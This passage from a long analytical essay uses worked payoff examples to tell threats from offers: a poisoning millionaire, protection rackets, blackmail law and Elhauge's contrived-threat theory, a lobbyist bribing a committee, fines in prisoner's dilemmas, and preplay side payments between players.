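Now suppose the millionaire poisoned the child so he could make his proposal. The causal graph now has another decision variable, M, for whether he poisons her. Arrows run from M to the child's health, and from the child's health to the mother's decision and the mother's utility. His later decision whether to pay still has its own rule, Π.

A late baseline sets Π to "never pay" and leaves M unchanged. The child is already ill, so W0 is −1,000 and the poisoner makes an offer. An early baseline also sets M to "don't poison". The child is then healthy, so refusing is worth 0 and sleeping with him for nothing is worth −200. These baseline values match the gunman's, as do the values under the proposal, so the poisoner makes a pure threat on the early baseline.

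The late baseline replaces only the last part of the millionaire's policy, while the early one replaces all of it. The difference between W and the early baseline is the sum of two effects:

−200 = −1,000 + 800.

The poisoning lowered the mother's welfare by 1,000, and the proposal then raised it by 800. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the dispute over coercive offers may be largely verbal, since the coercion seems to lie in the earlier obstruction. Separating the two effects supports this, at least where we know what the proposer did earlier. Joan McGregor disagreed, arguing that a party with far greater bargaining power can coerce a dependent one by using that power, wherever it came from. On her view, even the millionaire in the original case may be coercing the mother.

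In a less extreme version, the millionaire blocks a charity that had probability c of paying for the surgery. On the early baseline W0 is −1,000(1 − c), so by the overall test he makes a threat only if c is above 0.8. If c is 0.5, blocking the charity lowers the mother's expected welfare by 500 and his proposal raises it by 800, so he makes an offer even on the early baseline. By the option test he makes both a threat and an offer, as does a boatman who might have rescued the swimmer for free.

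### Selling protection

Protection rackets can work in the same way. Suppose a gang breaks a shop's windows every month, which costs the owner 30 each time, and then proposes to protect the shop for 20 a month. If the gang would otherwise carry on breaking windows, W0 is −30 and W is −20, so the gang is making an offer. If the baseline is set before the first broken window, W0 is 0 and the gang is making a threat.

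The late baseline doesn't always make the gang's proposal an offer. Like a slave-owner who gains nothing from the beatings, a gang that couldn't sell protection might have no reason to continue, and then its proposal is a threat on either baseline. In Wertheimer's version, a man says he will break a shop's windows unless the owner hires him to collect the garbage. Timing makes no difference there either, because he hasn't broken any windows yet.

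The early baseline gives an odd result when the damage is already done. Suppose a glazier secretly breaks a window at night and in the morning offers to mend it for 20, when leaving it broken would cost the owner 30. Compared with the day before, the owner is worse off whether he accepts or refuses, so the offer counts as a threat under the tests. The glazier has wronged the owner, but the owner risks nothing further from him by refusing. "Coercive offer" seems a better description, though the glazier may not be coercing anyone.

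We also have to decide whose acts to remove. If a rival gang would have charged the same, removing only the first gang's acts makes its proposal neither a threat nor an offer by the overall test, as with the gunman and the second robber. Zimmerman raises the same problem for wages. In a perfectly competitive market, removing one employer's offer changes nothing for the worker, who can get the same wage from another employer. We could show that the worker is being coerced only by using a baseline without any such offers.

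### How far back?

If the baseline is set just before the proposal, a proposer can first make the recipient worse off and then offer to undo the harm. Zimmerman discusses a dictator who takes away his subjects' civil rights and then returns them one at a time as rewards for unpleasant tasks. Under this baseline, each proposal to return a right counts as an offer.

Setting the baseline before the proposer first affected the recipient creates a different problem. Suppose the gunman who demands a man's wallet saved him from drowning ten years ago. Without any of the gunman's acts, the man would be dead, so the demand would count as an offer.

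An editor gave Zimmerman two cases in which the label depends on the date. In one, P steals a car that Q needs for his work and offers to return it if Q does a disagreeable task. In the other, Q stole the car from P years ago, and P now takes it back and makes the same offer. Suppose the car is worth 50 to Q and the task −10, so W is 40.

| Baseline set | P stole Q's car | P took back a car Q had stolen |
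|---|---|---|
| just before the proposal | 0: offer | 0: offer |
| before P took the car | 50: threat | 50: threat |
| before Q's theft | does not apply | 0: offer |

Zimmerman admitted he wasn't sure about the second case. If we use the last time before anyone had wronged anyone as the baseline, P makes a threat in the first case and an offer in the second, which seems right. But this rule needs a theory of who owned the car, so it brings back the moral baseline and its problems.

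A rule based on the proposer's reasons avoids this. We remove the possibility of making the proposal, let everyone choose again, and use the result as the baseline. This baseline excludes only what the proposer did solely for the sake of the proposal. In Zimmerman's example, one prosecutor brings a heroin charge because he has a strong case, and later thinks of a plea bargain. Another has a weak case and brings the same charge to frighten the defendant into a bargain. Without plea bargaining, only the first would have brought the charge, so he makes an offer and the second makes a threat. This fits Zimmerman's view that only the second prosecutor coerces, although Zimmerman doubted that intention matters in every case.

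The rule also gives plausible results for the dictator, for a gang that breaks windows only to sell protection, and for the gunman who once saved his victim, provided he didn't save him in order to demand his wallet later. The rule isn't arbitrary, because the proposer's plan determines the date. But it is lenient towards people who do harm for other reasons. If the millionaire poisoned the child out of hatred for her family and thought of his proposal only afterwards, the poisoning stays in the baseline, so W0 is −1,000 and his proposal to the mother counts as an offer.

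## The blackmailer: when the proposer's alternative decides the label

A man has letters that a politician would rather keep private, and he asks her for 20 to keep quiet. If she pays, he burns the letters. If she refuses, he publishes them, which leaves her 100 worse off. Unlike the millionaire who poisoned the child, he has done nothing to her before making his proposal. The label depends instead on what he would have done with the letters if no deal had been possible. Let p be the probability that he would have published them.

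With the proposal in force, v(comply) is −20 and v(refuse) is −100, so she pays and W = −20. At the baseline, he publishes with probability p whatever she does. Keeping her money is then worth −100p to her, and handing over 20 for nothing is worth −20 − 100p, so

W0 = −100p.

By the overall test he makes a threat when −20 < −100p, which is true exactly when p is below 0.2.

| p | v0(refuse), which is also W0 | v0(comply) | Option test | Overall test |
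|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −20 | threatens | threat |
| 0.05 | −5 | −25 | threatens and offers | threat |
| 0.2 | −20 | −40 | threatens and offers | neither |
| 0.5 | −50 | −70 | threatens and offers | offer |
| 0.95 | −95 | −115 | threatens and offers | offer |
| 1 | −100 | −120 | offers | offer |

The threshold of 0.2 is the price divided by the harm, so a higher price can turn an offer into a threat. If p is 0.5, a demand for 20 is an offer and a demand for 60 is a threat. Repeated demands have the same effect. If the man keeps copies and will ask for 20 four times, W is −80, and his proposal is an offer only if p is above 0.8.

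Under the option test, the proposal is a throffer for every p strictly between 0 and 1. If she refuses, the probability of exposure rises from p to 1, which lowers the value of refusing by 100(1 − p). If she pays, it falls from p to 0, which raises the value of complying by 100p. These two amounts are more informative than the label, which is the same at p = 0.01, where the proposal is nearly all threat, and at p = 0.99, where it is nearly all offer.

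### Two men with the same letters

Suppose a blackmailer who only wants money has the letters. Publishing them would earn him nothing and might get him sued for libel, so p is 0.05. The politician pays him 20 to avoid an expected loss of 5, so the proposal leaves her 15 worse off. Now suppose a journalist has the letters and his editor will pay 15 for the story, so p is 0.95. The politician pays the journalist 20 to avoid an expected loss of 95, so the proposal leaves her 75 better off.

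She may have no way of knowing which man she is dealing with, even afterwards. Both use the same words, both keep quiet if she pays and publish if she doesn't, and her payoffs from paying and from refusing are the same with either man. If she thinks the two are equally likely, the proposal is on average an offer worth 30 to her, although neither man has made her an offer of that size.

The price does give her some evidence. A journalist who could sell the story for 60 would not drop it for 20, so a low price suggests either that the story is worth little to him or that he never meant to publish it.

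The malicious man also gains by passing for the journalist, because the politician is then more likely to believe he will publish, and his demand looks like a favour. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture he first gave in 1959, used a small payoff matrix to show why a blackmailer's threat is hard to believe. The victim resists or complies, the blackmailer punishes or accepts, and punishing usually leaves the blackmailer worse off. Suppose refusal does not always lead to publication. If the politician puts the chance at 0.1, she will pay at most 10. If she believes in the editor and puts it at 0.95, she will pay up to 95.

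### Two lawful acts and one crime

Publishing embarrassing facts about someone is often lawful, and asking someone for money is lawful, but asking for money in return for not publishing can be a crime. Legal scholars call this the paradox of blackmail, and Gordon (1993), in *Truth and Consequences*, remarked that commentary on it kept growing. The journalist's case is especially puzzling because he may be free to publish, which leaves the politician worse off by 100, but not to sell her his silence, which leaves her worse off by only 20.

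In English law, the *Theft Act 1968* defines blackmail as an "unwarranted demand with menaces", made with a view to gain or with intent to cause loss. A demand is unwarranted unless the person making it believes both that he has reasonable grounds for it and that the menaces are a proper way to reinforce it. Someone who is owed 20 might believe he has reasonable grounds for demanding it, but he still commits blackmail if he threatens to expose an affair to get it and knows that this is not a proper way to collect a debt.

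This definition doesn't compare W with W0, so a journalist with p = 0.95 can be guilty, and his victim's gain of 75 is not in itself a defence. The menaces don't have to concern the speaker's own actions, so "pay me or my editor will print it" can also count.

A recent case shows where the victim's welfare does matter. In 2023 a man emailed a Member of Parliament saying he had a video the MP might want to see if he hoped to keep his seat, and that he would ask for a cash offer. The MP went to the police. There was no video of any misconduct, only one of the sender talking about an allegation. In *R v Robert Aiden Castle* (2025), the Court of Appeal upheld a sentence of 26 months. It held that the core of the offence is making unwarranted demands with threats, and that the fear of having to answer damaging allegations is enough even if the victim knows they are false. It agreed with the trial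 judge's decision to reduce the sentence because no video of misconduct existed.

With no video to publish, this looks like an empty threat, which leaves W equal to W0. But the MP said the email had seriously affected his mental health, and the calculation so far leaves out any harm from receiving a proposal. If the distress lowers his welfare by 5, v(comply) and v(refuse) both fall by 5, so even an empty threat makes him worse off. Courts weigh harm along with culpability in sentencing. The Sentencing Council's *Blackmail* (2025), the guideline now in force, gives a range from a community order to ten years in custody.

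### Contrived threats and uncontrived warnings

In *Contrived Threats v. Uncontrived Warnings* (2015), the legal scholar Einer Elhauge proposes a solution to the paradox that depends on p. A threat is contrived if the speaker would not have done what he threatens had he been unable to make the threat. If he would have done it anyway, he is giving an uncontrived warning. Elhauge applies the distinction to threats of otherwise lawful action, because the law already has a reason to condemn threats of unlawful acts such as shooting someone.

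Elhauge develops the idea with a case from 1902. A company hired fishermen in San Francisco for a season in Alaska, at $50 each plus two cents a salmon. Once there, they refused to work unless the company raised the $50 to $100. The company had put $150,000 into a cannery and couldn't find replacements in time, so it agreed, but a court refused to enforce the new terms. He argues that the fishermen's threat was contrived. Stopping work would have lost them the season's wages and left them to pay their own way home, so without the chance of a raise they would have kept fishing.

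Suppose instead that a rival in Alaska had offered the fishermen $90. They would then have left if the company could not raise their pay, so their demand for $100 would have been a warning. If a court refused to enforce the new deal, the fishermen would get $90 and the company would have no crew.

The same reasoning applies to the letters. Let t be what publishing is worth to the man, after subtracting his trouble and legal risk, and let silence without payment be worth 0 to him. If t is negative, he would not have published, so p is 0 and the threat is contrived. If t is between 0 and 20, he would have published, so p is 1 and both sides gain from the deal. If t is above 20, he has no reason to accept 20 for his silence.

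Elhauge then gives a different reason for banning each kind of blackmail. A contrived threat takes money from the victim without changing what the public learns, and it encourages people to waste effort digging up secrets. An uncontrived warning leads to a deal that benefits both parties, but the deal hides information the public would otherwise have received. If the letters reveal a crime, Elhauge thinks the public's interest clearly outweighs the parties' interest. If the letters are merely embarrassing, he finds the balance less clear and says that general contract law does not condemn such deals. He argues that theories based only on the victim's loss and the wasted effort (he includes Gordon's) can't explain bans on uncontrived blackmail, and that theories based only on the public's interest can't explain bans on contrived blackmail.

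Many blackmail statutes make no exception for uncontrived warnings about trivial secrets. Elhauge suggests this may be partly because courts would often mistake contrived threats for warnings. He points out that confidential lawsuit settlements also exchange money for silence, but nobody treats them as blackmail. The parties have already collected the information and usually dislike each other, so they might well have disclosed it anyway.

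A contrived threat can still be credible. Oren Bar-Gill and Omri Ben-Shahar proposed that courts enforce agreements to change a contract when the threat behind them was credible. They compare the victim's position under the deal with her position if she refused after hearing the threat. Here that means comparing W = −20 with v(refuse) = −100, so the deal looks good for the politician whatever p is. Elhauge objects that this protects the worst kind of contrived threat, the kind the speaker will carry out only because he made it. Credibility can also depend on the law, since a reputation for carrying out threats is worth more if courts enforce the agreements that threats produce.

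His baseline also differs from Schelling's, under which a statement is a warning if the speaker already has an incentive to do what he says. Suppose the malicious man first signs a contract with a newspaper that makes him pay a penalty if he doesn't deliver the letters. He then already has an incentive to publish when he approaches the politician. But he signed only to strengthen his demand, so the threat is still contrived. This matches the rule from the plea-bargaining cases, under which we remove the possibility of the proposal and let everyone choose again.

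### Spite, price and doubt

The distinction works less well for someone who would enjoy publishing. Suppose a former lover who hates the politician was going to post the letters tomorrow, but then thinks of asking her for 20 instead. Here p is 1, so his warning is uncontrived and his proposal is a pure offer. Most people would still call him a blackmailer, and probably a nastier one than the man who only wanted money.

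Elhauge's answer is mostly about evidence. Anger is easy to fake, and people can work themselves into a rage to make their threats more believable, so he thinks courts are right to look for an objective reason or a concrete benefit. But he accepts that courts that never made mistakes should allow warnings based on real spite. This may be a sensible policy for enforcing contracts, where banning the deal would only ensure that the letters came out. It still seems to fail as an account of what people mean by a threat, in the same way as the predicted baseline does for the slave-owner who likes beating people.

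The no-threat world can also be hard to specify. In one of Elhauge's examples, the price of metal rises and a supplier refuses to deliver castings unless the contract price goes from 50 cents to 75. Rivals sell the same castings for 55 cents, but with a delay of several months. Elhauge says a threat to stop deliveries at 50 cents may be uncontrived, but the demand for 75 is contrived because a smaller increase would have been enough.

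A journalist asks a politician for 90 to withhold a story that he would otherwise certainly publish, for an editor who pays 15. If the baseline removes the whole negotiation, there is no deal, W0 is −100, and he makes an offer. If the baseline removes only his insistence on more than he needs, there is a deal at the lowest price he would accept, W0 is −15, and he makes a threat. Elhauge concedes that his test doesn't help when two parties bargain over a surplus that neither could get elsewhere, since either could then accuse the other of a contrived threat.

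A court may also struggle to decide whether the man would have published, because often the most anyone can say is that he might have. Suppose p is 0.3. He would probably have kept quiet, so a court that goes by the balance of probabilities would find the threat contrived. But W0 is −30 and W is −20, so the politician gains 10 on average from the deal. For any p between 0.2 and 0.5, this legal standard and the overall test give opposite answers.

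### Can payoffs settle it?

Users of LessWrong, an online forum where decision theory has long been discussed, have argued about the same baseline. They often use "blackmail" for any kind of extortion, although the forum's page on the topic, Ravid and Raemon's *Blackmail / Extortion*, limits the word to threats to reveal information. The debate has a practical motive, because a rule popular among these users is to respond to offers but not to threats, and following it requires telling the two apart.

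In *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* (2010), Vladimir Nesov distinguishes blackmail from trade by comparing the options with a default. In blackmail, both of the victim's options are worse than the default, while in trade the options are better than the default. But once someone has made a demand, the default can no longer happen, and Nesov asks how the victim could tell the two situations apart from their payoffs alone. Without a default, he says, a blackmailer's not blowing up your car looks like a charitable gift. He suspects that "blackmail" is how it feels when the mind recommends not cooperating for reasons it can't explain, rather than a simple property of the decision problem.

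Nesov is right about the victim's payoffs, which are −20 and −100 for every value of p. Considering the proposer's payoffs as well sometimes settles whether a proposal is a threat or an offer. *The Blackmail Equation* (2010), Stuart Armstrong's account of a model by Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes a baron who threatens to reveal his affair with a countess unless she pays him 10. Exposure would lower each one's payoff by 100. The baron has four possible plans, because he can stay silent or reveal the affair in response to each of her two choices. If she takes his plan as fixed, his best plan is to reveal the affair only if she doesn't pay, and she pays.

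If no deal were possible, a rational baron would keep quiet, because he would lose 100 from exposure. So W0 is 0, W is −10, and his plan is a threat. But if he were someone who tells everyone everything, W0 would be −100 and the same plan would be an offer. We can infer the baseline from the payoffs only if we assume that he acts on them. Even with that assumption, the payoffs don't determine the baseline when publishing is worth exactly 0 to the proposer, just as they didn't for the boatman who didn't care whether the swimmer lived.

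Commenters on Nesov's post tried to define the default in other ways. One suggested asking what the other person would do if he did not think of you as responding to incentives. Nesov replied that such an agent isn't well defined, since we would still have to say how it does behave. The commenter had also noticed that the definition rewards people for becoming sadistic, because their threats would then look like offers. The commenter answered that these people would not have changed themselves if they hadn't expected their victims to respond, which is much like Elhauge's point about contrived anger. But this answer doesn't cover natural sadists. Another commenter proposed that the other person loses something by departing from the default. Someone replied that a madman who enjoys blowing up cars is still a blackmailer when he demands $10,000 to leave yours alone.

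A more promising suggestion is that people want traders to choose them and blackmailers to choose someone else. For the politician, this test gives the same result as the overall test. If the man knows she never pays, he does what he would have done without a deal, and her expected payoff is −100p. If he knows she does pay, she gets −20. A reputation for refusing therefore makes her better off exactly when p is below 0.2.

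However, not every threat identified in this way is objectionable. Suppose one of two flatmates has always done all the housework and says she will stop unless the other does half. He would have been better off if she had known from the start that he would never agree, so she has made a threat, but many people would say she should have made it sooner.

Armstrong's later post, *extortion and trade negotiations*, tests the idea of a default with a photographer who sells an adulterous couple the pictures he has taken of them. If he followed them to get these pictures and sell them, this is blackmail. If they wandered into a shot he wanted for something else, he is charging them for giving it up. Armstrong then imagines that photographers don't seek out such couples, but only those who happen to work where lovers meet can make a living, and the rest change jobs. Nobody has planned anything here,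 so a test based on the photographer's intentions would not count his demand as blackmail. Under Elhauge's test, which doesn't depend on purpose, the demand is a contrived threat, because if photographers could not sell silence, this one would have left the trade and there would be no picture.

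## The bribed committee: offers that harm everyone and fines that help everyone

A pure offer never lowers the welfare of a single rational recipient, and a pure threat never raises it. Both claims can fail when a proposer makes offers or threats to several people whose choices affect one another.

A committee of three votes on a bill that needs two votes to pass. Each member will lose 10 if it passes. A lobbyist promises each of them 11 for a decisive yes vote, meaning the bill would have failed without it, and 0.1 for any other yes vote. The scheme comes from Dal Bó's *Bribing Voters* (2000), in which a property developer wants three neighbours to sell her the green space they own together. The table gives one member's payoffs.

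| Yes votes from the other two | He votes no | He votes yes, without the promise | He votes yes, with the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0 | −10 | 1 |
| 2 | −10 | −10 | −9.9 |

If both colleagues vote no, the bill fails whatever he does, and a yes vote earns him 0.1. If exactly one votes yes, his own yes vote passes the bill, and the 11 he is paid more than covers his loss. If both vote yes, the bill passes whatever he does, and a yes vote again earns him 0.1. Voting yes is better in every case, so it is a strictly dominant strategy. The others reason the same way, so the bill passes unanimously and nobody's vote is decisive. Each member ends up with −9.9, and the lobbyist pays 0.3 in all.

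With the other members' votes held fixed, the promise raises the value of a member's yes vote by 0.1 or 11 and doesn't change the value of a no vote, so it is a pure offer by the option test. Without the lobbyist, the members would have voted no and lost nothing, so W0 is 0. With her promise, W is −9.9, so by the overall test she has threatened all three members.

The bill need not be worth much to her. She could impose losses of 30 to gain only 5. She could not do this to a single decision-maker who stood to lose 10, because he would want at least 10 for his consent. The members might doubt that someone who gains only 5 would pay the 22 she would owe if exactly two of them voted yes. Dal Bó considers members who ignore promises that add up to more than the lobbyist stands to gain. She can still pass the bill for almost nothing if it is worth more to her than the combined losses of two members,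 here 20. Unlike most buyers, she therefore does better if everyone knows how much she wants it.

### Why the votes are so cheap

Without promises, the vote has five Nash equilibria. In four of them, at most one member votes yes and the bill fails. In the fifth, all three vote yes, which is an equilibrium because no member can stop the bill by switching alone. Dal Bó excludes it because a no vote is never worse than a yes vote and is sometimes better. The value of W0 depends on this exclusion. If the members would have voted yes without the promises, W0 would be −10 and the scheme would be an offer worth 0.1 to each.

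The odd equilibrium also explains the price. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011), in *K-Implementation*, study an outsider who can't change the rules of a game or fine anybody, but can promise payments that depend on what all the players do. They work out the least she must actually pay to make a chosen outcome z dominant, in the sense that each player's part in it is never worse than any alternative and sometimes better:

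k(z) = Σᵢ maxₓ [Uᵢ(x, z₋ᵢ) − Uᵢ(z)]

Here x runs over player i's strategies and z₋ᵢ is what the others do in z. The sum adds up what each player could gain by switching strategies while the others stick to z. It is zero exactly when z is already a Nash equilibrium. A unanimous yes vote costs nothing, because nobody can gain by switching (the 0.3 only makes the preference for voting yes strict). A two-to-one vote costs 20, because each of the two yes voters could save 10 by switching.

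The same trick can help people. In an example from Monderer and Tennenholtz, two users each choose between a fast and a slow service. A user alone on the fast service gets 6, and a user alone on the slow one gets 4. If both choose the same service, each gets half of what a lone user would. An outsider promises the first user 10 if both choose the fast service, and the second user 10 if both choose the slow one. The first user now does better on the fast service whatever the second does, and the second does better on the slow service whatever the first does. They therefore choose different services, and the outsider pays nothing.

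Eidenbenz, Oswald and colleagues show in *Manipulation in Games* that a malicious outsider can often reduce the players' welfare by more than she spends. *Game Manipulators* (2023) describes outsiders who use binding offers to extract fees from the players, who can end up with less than in the original game.

### A fine that nobody pays

A prisoner's dilemma is enough to show the reverse case, a fine that helps everyone. Two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. An authority announces a fine of 3 for anyone who defects.

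| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect, no fine | 5 | 1 |
| Defect, fine of 3 | 2 | −2 |

Without the fine, defecting is better in both columns, so both players defect and get 1. With it, cooperating is better in both columns, so both cooperate and get 3, and the authority never collects the fine. The fine lowers the value of defecting by 3 and doesn't change the value of cooperating. It is therefore a pure threat under the option test, but an offer under the overall test because each player gains 2 from it.

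The fine's effect depends on its size. A fine of 0.5 changes nobody's behaviour and leaves each player with 0.5 instead of 1, so it is a threat by both tests. With a fine of 1.5, defecting is still the better reply to cooperation (3.5 against 3), but cooperating is now the better reply to defection (0 against −0.5). In one equilibrium the first player defects and gets 3.5 while the second cooperates and gets 0, and in another they swap places. By the overall test, the same fine is then an offer to the player who defects and a threat to the one who cooperates. The fine must exceed 2 to make both players cooperate whatever they expect of each other.

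### What the other recipients do

The proof for one recipient compared each option with the same option at the baseline, and only the proposer's response differed between the two. In the committee, the colleagues' votes differ as well. A no vote is worth 0 to a member when his colleagues vote no and −10 when they vote yes, and the lobbyist's promises change their votes from no to yes.

We can separate the two effects. Suppose first that a member's colleagues switch to yes but he has received no promise himself. The best he can get falls from 0 to −10. His own promise then raises it to −9.9, so

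−9.9 = −10 + 0.1.

In the prisoner's dilemma, if the other player switches to cooperating, the best an unfined player can get rises from 1 to 5. The fine on his own defection then lowers it to 3, for a total change of

2 = 4 − 2.

In both cases, the proposal made to a person affects him as its label suggests, but the proposals made to other people affect him more.

With several recipients, the definition of v(a) is ambiguous. It assumes the announced rule is in place and fixes one recipient's choice, but doesn't specify whether the others have adapted to the rule. So far we have assumed they have not, which makes the announcement a post-policy intervention for them. If they do adapt, the committee member gets −10 from a no vote and −9.9 from a yes vote, whereas both were worth 0 at the baseline (a lone yes vote doesn't pass the bill). Both options have become worse, so the scheme is a pure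 threat. For a player in the fined dilemma, the value of cooperating rises from 0 to 3 and the value of defecting from 1 to 2, so the fine is a pure offer.

On this reading the one-recipient result holds again, because each option includes the other people's reactions. But "I will fine you if you defect" then becomes a pure offer, which is hard to accept. Holding the others fixed seems closer to what people mean, since a speaker who makes a threat or an offer announces only her own response.

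### One label or three?

The lobbyist could also approach the members, A, B and C, one at a time. We assume that any member without a promise votes no.

| Promises made to | A's payoff | B's payoff | C's payoff | Lobbyist pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 | −10 | 22 |
| A, B and C | −9.9 | −9.9 | −9.9 | 0.3 |

Each new promise benefits the person who receives it. A gains 0.1, B gains 1, and C gains 0.1, since by then the bill is going to pass anyway. But the promise to B lowers C's payoff by 10. The promise to C makes A's and B's votes no longer decisive, which lowers each of their payoffs by 10.9 and saves the lobbyist 21.7.

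Fines follow the same pattern in reverse. If the authority fines only the first player, he cooperates and the second defects, so the first player's payoff falls from 1 to 0 and the second's rises from 1 to 5. If the authority fines the second player too, both cooperate, and the second player's payoff falls from 5 to 3 while the first's rises from 0 to 3. Each player would most like only the other to be fined, but both prefer two fines to none.

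This is a good reason to label each proposal separately, by its effect on the person it addresses. If we also add the proposals one at a time and compare each with the situation just before it, both tests classify the lobbyist's three proposals as offers and the authority's two as threats. The tests need not agree in every game. They agree here because each person's best choice stays the same when somebody else receives a promise or a fine, so we can analyse each new proposal as if its recipient were the only one.

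The lobbyist didn't threaten A and B, since their voting no would have had no bad consequence that their voting yes wouldn't also have had. Someone could object that she designed the three promises as one plan, and that her promise to C makes sense for her only because of the other two. That seems right as a matter of blame. A and B can fairly complain about what she did, but their complaint is about the promise she made to C.

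To label the whole scheme, we must also decide who its recipient is. If the three members could pool their money and act as one agent, they would have one member vote yes, collect 0.1 and let the bill fail. For that agent the scheme is a harmless pure offer, so it harms the members only because they decide separately.

Dubey and Sahi (2024), in *Contingent Transfers as an Incentive for Cooperation in Noncooperative Games*, study transfers of goods between players. They use "threats" for transfers at outcomes that the players never reach in equilibrium, rather than for the proposal or the scheme. By analogy, the fine of 3 and the lobbyist's 11 would both be threats, although the 11 is money for the recipient. These are the payments that change the players' behavior without ever being made. Dubey and Sahi point out that such transfers can turn any combination of pure strategies into an equilibrium,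 since a large enough penalty will deter any one player from leaving it. They therefore admit only transfers that the players actually make. Under that restriction, a lobbyist could not promise 11 for a decisive vote that nobody will cast, and a unanimous no vote would remain an equilibrium.

### Protecting the committee

Dal Bó's result holds for committees of any size above two and for any majority rule short of unanimity. Under unanimity, every yes vote is decisive when the bill passes, so the lobbyist would have to pay each of the three members 11, and each would end up 1 better off.

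The scheme also depends on what she can observe. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó 2007), the published version of the paper, stresses that she must be able to reward decisive votes differently. If her payments can depend only on how each member votes, she has to spend at least 20. If the ballot is secret and she can pay only for the result, the price is just over 20. In that case she compensates two members and leaves the third with −10, so she will still buy a bill that is worth, for example, 25 to her and costs the committee 30.

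Threatening the members with dismissal may not help. If a president threatens to dismiss a single regulator for approving a bad project, and he would lose 10 by being dismissed, a firm has to pay him at least 10 to approve it. If she threatens to dismiss a whole committee when the project passes, she recreates the original case, in which each member loses 10 if it passes and the lobbyist gets it through for almost nothing. A penalty for the vote itself works better. If voters at home punish each yes vote by 2, whether or not the project passes, the lobbyist must compensate every member and pays about 6.

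The members can also make promises to each other. Suppose they sign a contract under which each member pays 10 to every colleague who votes no. If all vote no, the payments cancel. But a member who joins two yes voters now gives up 20, and under Dal Bó's formula the lobbyist's cost is about 60. Informal agreements to vote no would not be enough, because voting yes would still be each member's dominant strategy. Dal Bó suggests that political parties may exist partly to enforce such bargains. *Stabilizing Welfare-Maximizing Decisions via Endogenous Transfers* (2026) studies voters who sign contracts like these before a vote that requires consensus. If no group of voters can gain by deviating together, and nobody is worse off for taking part, the decision maximises their total welfare.

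A right to change the voting rule gives weaker protection. If the members may switch to unanimity after hearing the lobbyist's promises, but only by a unanimous secret vote, she can pay one of them about 10 to block the change. If any single member can force the switch, she has to compensate all three, and she no longer profits from buying a bill that does more harm than good. But any member could then block every other bill too.

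### Offers between the players

The players in the prisoner's dilemma may not need an authority. If the first promises the second 2.5 for cooperating, the second cooperates, the first defects, and both end up with 2.5 instead of 1. If the second then makes the first the same promise, both cooperate, the payments cancel, and each gets 3. Valentin Goranko and Paolo Turrini give a similar example in *Non-cooperative games with preplay negotiations*.

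They also give a dilemma in which neither player will be the first to promise a payment. Mutual cooperation is worth 4 each and mutual defection 3 each, while a lone defector still gets 5 and the other player 0. To make cooperation the other's dominant strategy, one player would have to promise her more than 3. He would then defect and get 5, but keep less than 2 after paying her, which is worse than the 3 he would get by promising nothing. He can solve this with a conditional offer, "I will pay you 3 for cooperating if you promise me the same." If she accepts, neither can do better by defecting, and if she refuses, neither owes anything.

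Goranko and Turrini observe that, by exchanging large enough offers, players can make any outcome a dominant strategy equilibrium and divide its total payoff in any way. Rational players would not necessarily agree to such an arrangement. In *Two-player preplay negotiation games with conditional offers*, they treat the exchange of offers as a bargaining game and ask how efficient and fair its results are. The answer depends partly on whether a player can withdraw an offer and whether delay reduces the players' payoffs.

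Their offers are always promises to pay, but Goranko (2012), in *Transformations of normal form games by preplay offers for payments among players*, shows how to combine them into a fine. Suppose the first player wants the second to lose 3 for defecting. The first promises to pay 3 if the second cooperates, and the second promises to pay the first 3 whatever happens. If the second cooperates, the payments cancel. If the second defects, only the second's payment is due, and it works exactly like a fine. The second player has to agree to this arrangement, and a gunman's victim would have no reason to agree. In the dilemma, both players would agree to a matching pair of these contracts, because each would then get 3 instead of 1.

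Goranko also proves which payoff tables two players can reach with such offers. The total in each cell has to stay the same. For any two rows and two columns, the changes to one player's payoffs must also have the same sum along both diagonals, so the players can't change one cell and leave the rest of the table alone. This method therefore doesn't cover payments that depend on what everyone does, like the lobbyist's reward for a decisive vote.

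Jackson and Wilkie (2005), in *Endogenous games and mechanisms*, let players make those more flexible promises to each other. They characterise the possible outcomes and prove that some games end inefficiently, even though everyone knows the payoffs and contracts cost nothing. Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, illustrate the problem with two drivers heading towards each other.

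| (first driver, second driver) | Second swerves | Second goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| First swerves | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| First goes straight | 2, 0 | −10, −10 |

The best total is 3, when the first driver swerves and the second goes straight. But the first driver can promise to pay the second 20 if that happens, and nothing otherwise. Swerving would then give her −19 if he goes straight, so she prefers to go straight whatever he does, and he has to swerve. She gets 2 instead of 1, and he gets 0 instead of 2. He is the only recipient, and if her driving were held fixed, the promise would only improve his options. It harms him because it commits her to going straight, much as a contract with a penalty commits Schelling's threatener.

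Geffner and colleagues propose to prevent such ambushes by letting players add only a small amount to their promises in each round and letting any player end the negotiation after any round. They prove that, for any Nash equilibrium of the original game except some degenerate ones, a small enough cap on these additions lets the players reach every division of the largest possible total that gives each player more than that equilibrium does.

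In one of their examples, two players get 0 each if both choose A and −2 each if they choose differently. If both choose B, the first player gets 10 and the second gets −3. In each of six rounds, the first player promises to pay the second 1 more if both choose B, until that outcome is worth 4 to her and 3 to him. If either departs from this plan, the promises stop and both choose A, which is still an equilibrium because promises are capped and a single one is too small to change that. A player who breaks off the talks therefore gets 0, the same as he would have had without them, so by the option test this sanction isn't a threat.

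Players who can't pay each other can instead promise to destroy some of their own payoff. Geffner and colleagues prove that these players can still reach any outcome that all of them strictly prefer to the original equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player could gradually pledge to destroy part of what he would gain by defecting, in effect fining himself for it. Both would end up cooperating and getting 3 each.

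## The ultimatum game: when each side can call the other's demand a threat

Two strangers can have 10 between them if they agree on how to divide it. One of them, the divider, proposes a split. The other, the responder, accepts or rejects it, and if he rejects it both get nothing. Economists call this the ultimatum game. (They also call the divider the proposer, but here either player can be a proposer, since either can announce a plan that depends on what the other does.)

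Suppose the money comes in units of 1. A responder offered 1 gets 1 by accepting and 0 by rejecting, so he accepts. The divider can foresee this, so she offers 1 and keeps 9, which is a subgame perfect outcome.

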